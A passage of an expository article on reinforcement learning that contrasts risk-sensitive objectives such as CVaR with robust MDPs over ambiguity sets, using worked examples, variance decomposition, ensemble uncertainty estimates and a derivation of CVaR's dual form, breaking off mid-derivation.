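# Risk aversion and robustness to model error in reinforcement learning

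## Random outcomes, wrong models and the objectives for each

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Its usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The return is the total reward of one episode, possibly discounted so that later rewards count for less. Most methods look for the policy with the highest mean return.

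A policy that looks good by this standard can still do badly for two reasons. The world may be random, so that some episodes turn out poorly even though the designer got every probability right, or the designer may have planned with the wrong probabilities. Researchers have developed risk-sensitive objectives for the first problem and robust objectives for the second. They have also proved that the two families of objectives coincide in certain cases, and some conclude that a risk-averse policy is also robust. Choosing an objective, or judging that conclusion, first requires understanding how the two problems differ.

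### Bad luck and a bad model

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes, includes a three-state MDP that can show both failures. The agent begins in a start state and has two actions. Action $a_1$ leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state with probability $1-p$; action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. The agent then returns to the start. Passing through the good state earns a reward of 1, and the bad state earns nothing. Suppose an episode lasts ten rounds, without discounting, so that the return is the number of visits to the good state.

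Suppose the designer believes that $p = 0.8$. The transition probabilities that the designer believes and plans with are called the nominal model. Under this model, the best policy is to always play $a_1$, which gives a mean return of 8.

Even if the designer's belief about $p$ is exactly right, the return still varies. About 3 episodes in 100 bring five visits or fewer. These low counts are due to chance, and learning more about $p$ would not prevent them. Randomness that remains when the model is known exactly is usually called aleatoric uncertainty.

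If $p$ is really 0.3, the same policy has a mean return of 3, while playing $a_2$ throughout would have returned 7. An episode with three good visits is now typical, and averaging over more episodes will not remove the loss. Ignorance about which model is true is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, makes the same distinction in the terms of decision analysis, where "uncertainty" refers to random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" to unknown probabilities.

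Sometimes the agent can collect the missing data during the episode. In one version of Grand-Clément's example, $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. A policy that ignores the past can guarantee a mean of no more than 5 over ten rounds, which it achieves by tossing a coin in each round. A policy that tosses a coin only to choose its first action, observes the outcome, and then repeats that action or switches for good has a mean of 9.5 whichever value is true. When $p$ is known to be 0.8, observing past rounds does not help in this way because they carry no information about the next one.

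Wrong models are common because designers mostly estimate transition probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui observe in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that these estimates are often far from accurate and that the optimal policy can be very sensitive to them. Optimisation adds to the error, because a planner that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024) point out in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of the field, that in sequential problems this bias persists through the whole planning period, so it can do more damage than in a single decision.

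### Scoring a policy by its bad episodes

A risk-averse decision maker gives up some mean return for protection against large losses. A risk-averse objective replaces the mean with a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution of the return into one number.

For MDPs, the tradition goes back to *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972), which maximises the certain equivalent of the reward, the sure payment a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble. With a constant degree of risk aversion $\theta > 0$, the certain equivalent of a return $R$ is $-\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta R}]$. For small $\theta$ this is close to the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance, so a larger $\theta$ penalises spread more heavily. Howard and Matheson gave a value-iteration method for processes of finite duration and a policy-iteration method for the infinite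 case. *Tutorial on Risk-averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) describes expected-utility objectives, of which this is one, as difficult to specify; few designers could say what $\theta$ should be.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is easier to interpret. At level $\alpha$, it is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the mean return, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst return possible under the model.

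The measure came to reinforcement learning from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique for optimising it in 2000. The technique rests on a formula in which CVaR is itself the solution of a small maximisation over a threshold $w$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) \;=\; \max_{w}\;\Big\{\, w \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-R)^+\big] \Big\}$$

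Here $(x)^+$ stands for $x$ when $x$ is positive and for zero otherwise, so the expectation is the average shortfall of the return below the threshold. (Much of the literature works with costs and has a minimum here. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, do so, and putting minus the return for the cost turns their formula into this one.)

We can see why the formula works by raising $w$ by a small step. The first term grows by the size of the step, and the second subtracts an additional $P(R<w)/\alpha$ times the step. The expression therefore rises while $P(R<w)$ is less than $\alpha$ and falls once it is greater. It peaks at the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, called the value at risk in finance. Maximizing over $w$ gives both the value at risk, which is the best $w$, and the CVaR, which is the maximum.

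Take a return that is 0 with probability 0.05, 4 with probability 0.15 and 10 with probability 0.80. Its mean is 8.6. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of all the zeros, which make up 0.05, and another 0.05 of the fours, so CVaR at 0.1 is $(0.05 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 4)/0.1 = 2$. The formula agrees:

| Threshold $w$ | Average shortfall | $w$ minus ten times the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
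| 4 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.4 | −4 |

Many descriptions define CVaR as the mean return given that the return is at or below the quantile. In this case, that definition wrongly gives 3, because it counts all of the fours when only a third of them belong to the worst tenth. As Chow and colleagues note, the definition is valid when the return has zero probability of exactly equalling the quantile. For simulated returns and lists of scenarios, that probability is always positive. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to cover such cases.

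In the ten-round example, always playing $a_1$ has a mean return of 8 and a CVaR at 0.1 of about 5.6 under the nominal model, where $p = 0.8$. If $p is actually 0.3$, the mean return is 3, well below the nominal model's average for the worst tenth of episodes.

### Scoring a policy by the worst plausible model

The robust approach replaces the single nominal model with a collection. An ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ (many authors write "uncertainty set") contains the transition models that the designer regards as plausible. A robust MDP is an MDP in which a policy's score is its mean return under the worst model in that set, so the best policy $\pi$ solves

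$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[R].$$

Authors often present this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary, "nature", then picks the model under which that policy does worst. The score within each model is still the mean return, so a robust MDP of this kind gives no extra weight to unlucky outcomes.

The set can come from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in another work called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use an observed history to construct a confidence region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. They look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over this region. Whenever the true model lies inside the region, the policy's true mean return is at least as high as its worst-case score, so this lower bound holds with probability at least $1-\beta$.

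An ambiguity set is rectangular if the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately at each state, or separately at each state-action pair. Iyengar describes this property as "a sort of independence assumption", in which a choice made at one point does not limit later choices. It often fails in practice. For example, if one unknown number, such as the slipperiness of a floor, affects a robot's movements everywhere, the plausible models do not form a rectangular set. If a designer uses a rectangular set anyway, the worst case can include a different slipperiness at every state, and the resulting policy will tend to be too cautious.

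Designers accept this because a rectangular set lets the agent solve the robust problem by working backwards one step at a time, as in an ordinary MDP, with a small worst-case problem inside each step. Without rectangularity the general problem is NP-hard, as Ou and Bi show in their review, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

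The robust tradition is about as old as the risk-sensitive one. Satia and Lave studied MDPs with imprecisely known probabilities in 1973, and much of the work that followed confined the probabilities to sets defined by linear inequalities. Ou and Bi object that these sets require heavy computation and can represent statistical error so poorly that the policies become excessively conservative. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently published similar theories that gave the approach its modern form. Both built their sets from statistical confidence regions. In the earlier conference version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui count the observed transitions out of each state and keep every set of probabilities under which those counts are likely enough. The extra computation over an ordinary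 MDP grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

### Three actions, four objectives

A one-step problem is enough to make the objectives disagree. The agent has one decision to make, with three actions to choose from.

- Action A pays 5 for certain.
- Action B pays 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The designer has measured these odds over thousands of trials.
- Action C pays 9 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The nominal model has it succeeding every time, but this rests on a few trials, and any success probability from 0.4 to 1 is plausible.

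The range for C reflects the uncertainty left by a very small sample. Suppose the designer tried C four times and it succeeded every time. The best single estimate of its success probability is then 1, but an action with a success probability of 0.4 would also have about a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding four times in a row. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval therefore extends down to about 0.4. For B, the corresponding interval after 4,000 trials would be so narrow that the mean could shift by only about 0.12 in either direction. The table below leaves out this uncertainty about B.

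| | Mean, nominal model | CVaR at 0.1, nominal model | Worst-case mean | Worst-case CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Action B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Action C | 9 | 9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Best action | C | C | B | A |

B fails a fifth of the time, so the worst tenth of its outcomes are all zeros and its CVaR at 0.1 is 0. Under the nominal model, C never fails and always yields 9, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 9. Under the worst plausible model, C succeeds with probability 0.4, so its mean is $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$. C fails six times in ten under this model, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 0, the same as B's.

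An agent that maximises the worst-case mean chooses B. It accepts a one-in-five chance of getting nothing because the odds are well established and the average is good. An agent that maximises the worst-case CVaR chooses A, because only A's sure payment protects against both bad luck and a wrong model.

More data would change the robust choice. After 32 successes in 32 trials, the interval for C would begin at about 0.89, so its worst-case mean would exceed 8 and C would rank above B. A milder aversion to risk would favor B over A, since the CVaR of B exceeds 5 once $\alpha$ is above 0.4.

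A CVaR maximiser's preference for C is much harder to change. The CVaR of a return that is always 9 is 9 at every level, so C remains the best choice when $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.01 or 0.001. Even the most risk-averse agent therefore chooses C, the action the designer knows least about. The calculation uses only the nominal distribution, so it would give 9 whether that distribution was estimated from four trials or four million.

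This is hard to reconcile with a well-known claim by Chow and colleagues, who recommend CVaR as a unified framework for both random outcomes and modelling errors. They separate the same two problems: risk-sensitive MDPs deal with the variability of the outcome, and robust MDPs with its sensitivity to modelling errors. They then prove that CVaR equals the mean under the worst model within a certain error budget, and call this an interpretation of CVaR "as a Robustness Measure". Grand-Clément derives an equality of the same kind, so the conflict does not come from a mistake in one proof.

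An agent that maximises CVaR chooses C, which seems to conflict with calling CVaR a robustness measure. If the equality holds, the set of models corresponding to CVaR at 0.1 must exclude the one in which C fails six times in ten.

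## Deciding which kind of uncertainty a problem has

Action C looked safe under CVaR because the designer's ignorance about it never entered the calculation. To avoid that mistake, a designer has to sort the uncertainty in a problem before choosing an objective. Three questions do most of the sorting:

- Would more data shrink it?
- Does it take a new value in every episode, or a single value for the whole deployment?
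- Does its effect average out over many episodes?

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the question about data to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and counts ignorance of the rewards or the transitions as epistemic.

For a delivery drone, the answers might look like this:

| Source of uncertainty | Would more data shrink it? | New or fixed? | Averages out? |
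|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts on a route with a long weather record | No | New each flight | Yes |
| Weight of the parcel, drawn from a known range | Only within the flight | New each flight | Yes |
| Air drag, estimated from a few test flights | Yes | Fixed | No |
| Battery wear | Yes, but old data go stale | Drifts | Partly |

The parcel's weight is hard to classify. The drone can estimate the weight from its climb, so data help during the flight, but the next flight brings a different parcel. When scoring a policy over many flights, the designer can treat the weight as randomness, provided the distribution of weights is known. Drift is hard to classify for a different reason. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark of random environments, lists it as a separate type because the environment becomes less like the data and a model's prediction error grows with time.

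Whether more data helps also depends on what it contains. If two situations look identical to the agent but behave differently, the outcomes seem more random than they are, and *STORI* counts this as variance on top of the environment's true randomness. A drone without a wind sensor could log a million more flights with the same spread of outcomes, while adding the sensor would reduce that spread at once.

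Whether randomness averages out depends on who bears the loss. Rigter considers the robust objective natural for a policy that runs many times, since fluctuations between runs cancel out. But he describes an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients and harms a few. A hospital's results average over all its patients, but each patient gets only one outcome. Randomness also doesn't average out when a crash ends the deployment.

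### Two coins

Suppose heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. The designer knows that one coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails.

For a single toss, both coins pay 1 with probability one half. A risk measure depends only on the distribution of the return, so every risk measure gives them the same value. For example, CVaR is 0 for both at any level $\alpha$ up to 0.5 and $(\alpha-0.5)/\alpha$ above that.

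Over 100 tosses, the fair coin's average payment has a standard deviation of 0.05 and will probably fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The stuck coin's average is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. CVaR now differs between the coins. At level 0.1, it is about 0.41 for the fair coin and 0 for the stuck one. The risk measure is the same as before, but it now applies to 100 tosses of one coin.

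If someone replaced the stuck coin before every toss with one from a bag where half the coins are stuck on heads and half on tails, the standard deviation would drop to 0.05. The risk comes from using the same unknown coin for every toss. It therefore matters whether an unknown quantity changes between episodes, because a simulator that draws a new floor friction for every episode can make a fixed but unknown friction look harmless.

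### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance puts numbers on the two parts. Let $M$ be the unknown model, with a probability for each possibility, and let $R$ be the return of one episode. Write $\mu$ for the overall mean of $R$ and $m(M)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]$ for its mean under model $M$. The deviation of the return from its overall mean then splits in two:

$$R-\mu \;=\; \big(R-m(M)\big)+\big(m(M)-\mu\big).$$

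Square both sides and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes, because once $M$ is fixed the second bracket is a constant and the first has mean zero. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid M)\big]}_{\text{randomness}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]\big)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

Over $n$ episodes with the same model, and with returns that are independent once the model is fixed, the average return has variance

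$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid M)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]\big).$$

Only the randomness term shrinks with $n$. The table applies this to the two coins and to a third, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6.

| Coin | Randomness | Ignorance | Standard deviation, one toss | Standard deviation, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
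| Stuck | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Most real problems resemble the third coin. Ignorance contributes only 4 per cent of the variance of one toss, so a designer studying single tosses would probably dismiss it. Over 100 tosses it contributes about 81 per cent.

The formula requires a probability for every model. If the designer has only a set of plausible models, the ignorance term is undefined, and only the range of $\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]$ across the set remains.

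### How deep reinforcement learning estimates the two parts

In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks estimate returns for problems too large for tables. Researchers rarely have an explicit list of models to average over, so they estimate both randomness and ignorance from the networks.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, by training a network to predict the whole distribution of the return from each state and action. One common method, QR-DQN, represents this distribution by a set of quantiles. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that the variance of the learned distribution should converge to approximately the aleatoric uncertainty.

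The usual tool for estimating ignorance is an ensemble of neural networks that start from different random weights and learn from different random subsets of the experience. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarcer. Bootstrapped DQN treats a randomly picked network as a draw from the posterior, the distribution over possible value functions given the data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, adds further variation with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each neural network.

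An ensemble of distributional networks provides both estimates. Let $\theta_\tau(\psi)$ be the quantile at level $\tau$ that member $\psi$ predicts. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues start from a split that Clements and colleagues introduced in 2019:

$$\text{randomness}=\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_\psi\,\theta_\tau(\psi)\big],\qquad \text{ignorance}=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathrm{Var}_\psi\,\theta_\tau(\psi)\big].$$

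This split also uses the law of total variance, but it conditions on the quantile level, whereas the coin calculation conditioned on the model. The results can differ. Suppose one member predicts a return of 4 or 6 and another predicts 0 or 10, all with equal odds. The total variance is 13. Conditioning on the model attributes all of it to randomness, because both members have a mean of 5. The Clements split averages the members' quantiles to get 2 and 8, attributes the variance of those averages, 9, to randomness, and attributes the remaining 4 to ignorance.

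Both answers can be right, depending on the objective. The two members predict the same mean return, so someone maximising the mean can ignore their disagreement. But they disagree about how bad a bad episode is, which matters to someone maximising CVaR.

### How each estimate leaks into the other

These estimates are much less clean than the coin calculation. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that the two parts have no universally accepted definition. They released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known answers for testing estimates of the two parts. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a 2024 experiment that applied a standard split to an ensemble of image classifiers. The two estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice they measured the same thing.

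In reinforcement learning, the best-known confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty is mistaking randomness for ignorance. Researchers often reward an exploring agent for finding things it cannot predict. If the environment contains a television showing static, the agent may stay in front of it because static is always unpredictable. Hou, An and Du (2025) observe in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that most methods for filtering out such noise need either strong assumptions about the states or a great deal of data. Their method rewards the agent when its model's prediction error falls after an update, which tests whether more data reduces the uncertainty. Static never becomes easier to predict, so it soon stops earning a reward.

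The same confusion affects learning from stored experience. Many agents most often replay the transitions with the largest prediction errors. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tested this rule on a choice between five options with the same mean reward but increasing noise. The agent kept replaying the noisiest option, even when its estimate of that option's mean was already good.

Predictive variance reliably shows where a model lacks knowledge only if noise is the same everywhere. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when noise differs between states, the variance mixes noise with the model's lack of knowledge, but the expected information gain from a new observation still identifies the regions where the model lacks knowledge.

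A related problem is that ensemble disagreement can be high either because a state is noisy or because it is unfamiliar. With $n$ samples of a return whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the estimated mean is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A state with $\sigma=10$ and 100 visits therefore produces about as much disagreement as a state with $\sigma=1$ and a single visit. The mean is uncertain in both cases, but for different reasons that cannot be distinguished from the disagreement alone. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, decline to equate ensemble disagreement with purely epistemic uncertainty, and this caution seems right.

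Some researchers use this overlap deliberately. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li et al., 2026) aims to penalise the variance of the return, which usually requires a second learned estimator. One of its methods instead keeps ten copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the transitions, and uses the spread between copies as the penalty. The paper reports large reductions in variance in its experiments, plausibly because noisy states also have noisy estimates. But the spread measures estimation error. Under the shrinking step sizes that the convergence proof assumes, the copies should come to agree, and the penalty should fade even where returns stay just as random. The proof does not rule this out, because it requires only that the penalty be bounded.

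The opposite error, in which a learned return distribution shows randomness that does not exist, has had less attention. Prasad (2026) tested for it directly in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*. He trained 33 agents on three small video games, using QR-DQN and two other distributional methods, then looked for states where the learned distributions implied a risk trade-off between the two best actions, meaning that neither was better at every quantile. He restarted the simulator from each state he examined and played 2,000 continuations per action.

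He used the continuations to refute 40 to 95 per cent of the strongest 2 per cent of these claimed trade-offs, depending on the game and the method, and could confirm almost none. Some of the clearest failures came from Breakout, in which the player must keep a ball in play. In states where the ball was already lost, all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, yet the network predicted a wide spread of returns.

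A test that confirms almost nothing might be broken, so Prasad also tried the procedure on a corridor where the true risk is known. Each step offers a choice between a safe reward and a gamble with the same mean. The procedure confirmed 97 per cent of the trade-offs in the corridor, which shows that the networks can learn risk when it is real and easy to see. The video games seem to contain few real trade-offs between the best actions, so his result mainly concerns false alarms, and selecting the strongest apparent trade-offs will tend to select the largest errors.

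The false alarms still affected decisions. He compared choosing the action with the higher learned CVaR at 0.1 to choosing the one with the higher learned mean. In Breakout, CVaR picked out the safer action in 81 per cent of the flagged states where he could determine which action was safer, against 44 per cent for the mean. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the figures were 34 per cent for CVaR and 63 per cent for the mean. He found no way to tell from the network alone which method would be more reliable in a given game.

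The spurious spread also did not behave like uncertainty from a shortage of data, which more training would normally reduce. In Breakout, the refutation rate for top claims was 81 per cent after 500,000 training steps and 83 per cent after three million. Agents trained from different random seeds barely reproduced one another's claims. Prasad attributes the spread to the learning process, which makes it a third source of error alongside randomness and a shortage of data. Averaging five networks reduced the refutation rate from 95 to 57 per cent in one game but only from 100 to 98 per cent in another.

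Both estimates can also fail to reflect ignorance. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that if all members of an ensemble start out identical, their disagreement is zero however wrong they are. To catch such shared errors, they add the distance between the ensemble's prediction and its learning target. *Risk and Anomaly Identification* instead adds a training term that pushes the members' mean estimates apart, but the size of the disagreement then depends partly on how strongly the designer weights that term.

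Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a less obvious version in agents that plan with a learned model of images. Such a model compresses what the agent sees and predicts the future in compressed form. Disagreement between five one-step predictors was a good signal of local ignorance. But over long predicted sequences, the states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The disagreement fell even though the predictions were still far from what the real environment would have done, and the model could then overestimate the return.

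*UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, takes a more favourable view of ensemble disagreement. It treats disagreement as a reliable proxy for ignorance in regions absent from the training data, though the scale of disagreement varies between tasks. The two positions are compatible if the favourable one applies to individual predictions. A return depends on a whole sequence of predictions, and low disagreement is weaker evidence that the model has the return right.

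These leaks matter for robust objectives because designers increasingly build ambiguity sets from such estimates. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, constructs its set from the spread of an ensemble's value estimates. A designer can check the estimates by retraining on twice as much data, which should shrink the estimate of ignorance and leave the estimate of randomness roughly unchanged. If a simulator allows restarts, repeated runs from one state measure its randomness without relying on the network, but they don't test whether the simulator matches the world.

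### Whether unknown odds deserve separate treatment

Even with perfect estimates, one could ask why ignorance should count differently from chance. The classic argument comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. A ticket names an urn and a colour, and pays 100 if the next ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people prefer a ticket on the first urn, whether it names red or black.

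No single probability can explain a preference for the known urn on both red and black. Preferring it for red implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two probabilities must sum to one. Risk aversion cannot explain the preference either, since every ticket pays 100 or nothing.

Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets should not reverse the preference, because it adds the same prize to each when a yellow ball is drawn. But it also gives the bet on black a known 60 in 90 chance of winning, and people seem to value that.

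The stuck coin is a milder case than the unknown urn because its odds were given as even, so a single toss is an ordinary gamble. It would resemble Ellsberg's urn if nobody knew how likely each side was.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such preferences a formal basis in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Their central axiom concerns hedging: if a person is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them must be at least as good. Betting on a colour chosen by a fair coin, for example, wins with probability one half whatever the unknown urn contains. With their other axioms, this implies that the person acts as if holding a set $C$ of probability distributions and ranks each action $f$ by

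$$\min_{q\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[u(f)\big],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome. Suppose utility equals money and $C$ allows any share of red balls from 0.3 to 0.7. A ticket on either colour from the unknown urn is then worth 30, and one on the known urn is worth 50, as Ellsberg's subjects would have it.

A robust MDP scores policies in the same way, with transition models in place of the distributions $q$. But Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's choices, while designers usually derive it from data. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows the worst-case rule is a coherent way to choose, but it does not establish which models belong in the set.

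Bayesians reply that a single prior should be enough. With no reason to favour either colour, the probability of red is one half, so the two urns are equally good for one draw. One prior is also enough for the two coins, because a prior over the stuck coin gives the standard deviation of 0.5 over 100 tosses. On this view, Ellsberg's subjects are making a mistake that a designer should not build into a machine.

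A prior also fixes much of what went wrong with action C, which paid 9 on success and had succeeded in all four trials. With a uniform prior over C's success probability, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after those four successes is 5/6. C then has a mean of 7.5 and ranks below B, which has a mean of 8. The chance of failure is 1/6, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures, and C's CVaR at 0.1 falls from 9 to 0.

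The weakness of this reply is that it depends on the prior. If the designer had begun with a prior worth nine successes in ten earlier trials, the chance of success would be 13/14, C's mean would be about 8.4, and C would rank above B. Four trials are too few to show which prior is better. The worst-case rule avoids having to choose a prior, but Rigter warns that it can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to guard against a very unlikely one. Other methods keep a prior but apply one risk measure to the randomness and another to the uncertainty about the model, as Han, He and Liu (2026) do in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

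The dispute matters most when data are scarce. After 32 successes in 32 trials, C has a mean of about 8.7 under the uniform prior and 8.8 under the optimistic one, and its worst-case mean is just above 8. C now ranks above B in all three calculations.

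## Translating a CVaR level into a set of models

A designer who uses a worst-case rule has to supply a set of models, whereas CVaR requires only the nominal model and a level $\alpha$. But if the equality Chow and colleagues prove is right, a designer who picks $\alpha$ also picks a set of models, and it should be possible to write that set down. The derivation starts by fixing a policy, so that the nominal model determines the distribution of the return.

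### Reweighting the outcomes

Suppose an adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$ and wants to make the mean return as low as possible. The factors have to lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities still have to sum to 1. The lowest mean the adversary can reach is exactly the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\;=\;\min_{\xi}\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\xi R]\;:\;0\le \xi\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\;\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1\Big\}$$

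The expectations here use the nominal probabilities. This formula is called the dual form of CVaR, and it follows from the earlier formula with the threshold $w$. For any threshold and any permitted factors,

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi R]\;=\;w+\mathbb{E}[\xi(R-w)]\;\ge\;w-\mathbb{E}\big[\xi(w-R)^+\big]\;\ge\;w-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(w-R)^+\big].$$

The equality holds because the factors average 1. The first inequality drops the outcomes above the threshold, which can only lower the sum, and the second replaces each factor with its largest permitted value. CVaR is the maximum of the right-hand side over $w$, so no permitted reweighting brings the mean below CVaR.

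The adversary reaches this bound by multiplying the probability of every outcome below the $\alpha$-quantile by $1/\alpha$ and that of every outcome above it by zero. Outcomes at the quantile get whatever factor makes the probabilities sum to 1. When $w$ equals the quantile, both inequalities then hold with equality.

The earlier return is 0 with probability 0.05, 4 with probability 0.15 and 10 with probability 0.80. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 10. It raises the probability of 0 from 0.05 to 0.5 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to 4, a factor of 10/3, which leaves 10 with probability 0. The new mean is $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 4=2$, which equals the CVaR found before.

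The dual form also explains why CVaR ranked action C first. C has zero probability of failing under the nominal model, and any multiple of zero is zero. The set therefore excludes the model in which C fails six times in ten, however small $\alpha$ is.

### From trajectories to transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the adversary changes transition probabilities rather than reweighting returns, and it isn't obvious which changes correspond to which reweighting factors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* connects the two by treating a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, as a single outcome.

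For example, an agent tosses a fair coin twice and earns 1 for each success. After the first toss it always enters the same middle state, so the outcome of that toss can't be determined from the state. The return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At $\alpha=3/4$ the CVaR is $(\tfrac14\times 0+\tfrac12\times 1)/\tfrac34=\tfrac23$, and no factor may exceed $4/3$.

The adversary puts the full factor on the three trajectories that contain a failure and removes the fourth:

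| First toss, second toss | Nominal probability | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Failure, success | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Success, failure | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Success, success | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The transition probabilities follow from these by division. The first toss succeeds with probability 1/3. The second toss is still fair after a failure, but it never succeeds after a success. These are the odds of drawing twice, without replacement, from a hat that holds one winning ticket and two blanks. If a designer plans for two independent fair tosses but the prizes really come from such a hat, the designer has made the error this adversary would choose.

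The same division works for any trajectory reweighting. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, meaning all the states and actions so far, and let $L(h_t)$ be the average factor over the trajectories that begin with $h_t$, weighted by their nominal probabilities. Under the reweighted distribution, the history $h_t$ is $L(h_t)$ times as likely as it was. Dividing the new probability of a longer history by that of the shorter one gives

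$$Q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;=\;\frac{L(h_{t+1})}{L(h_t)}\;P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal model and $Q$ the perturbed one. The fraction is the step ratio, the amount by which the adversary has changed the probability of that one transition. In the two-toss example, $L$ is 4/3 after a first failure and 2/3 after a first success. A failure following a success therefore has a step ratio of $(4/3)/(2/3)=2$, which turns a probability of one half into certainty.

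When the step ratios along a trajectory are multiplied together, all the intermediate terms cancel. The average factor at the start is 1, so the product is simply the factor $\xi$ of the whole trajectory. This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the trajectory under the perturbed model divided by its probability under the nominal one. The limit on the factors thus becomes a limit on products:

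$$\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{Q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\qquad\text{on every trajectory of } H \text{ steps.}$$

The argument also runs backwards. If someone proposes perturbed transition probabilities that satisfy this inequality and never give a positive probability to a transition the nominal model rules out, their products are permitted factors. They average 1 automatically, since the probabilities out of each history sum to 1. Writing $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ for the set of all such models, we have

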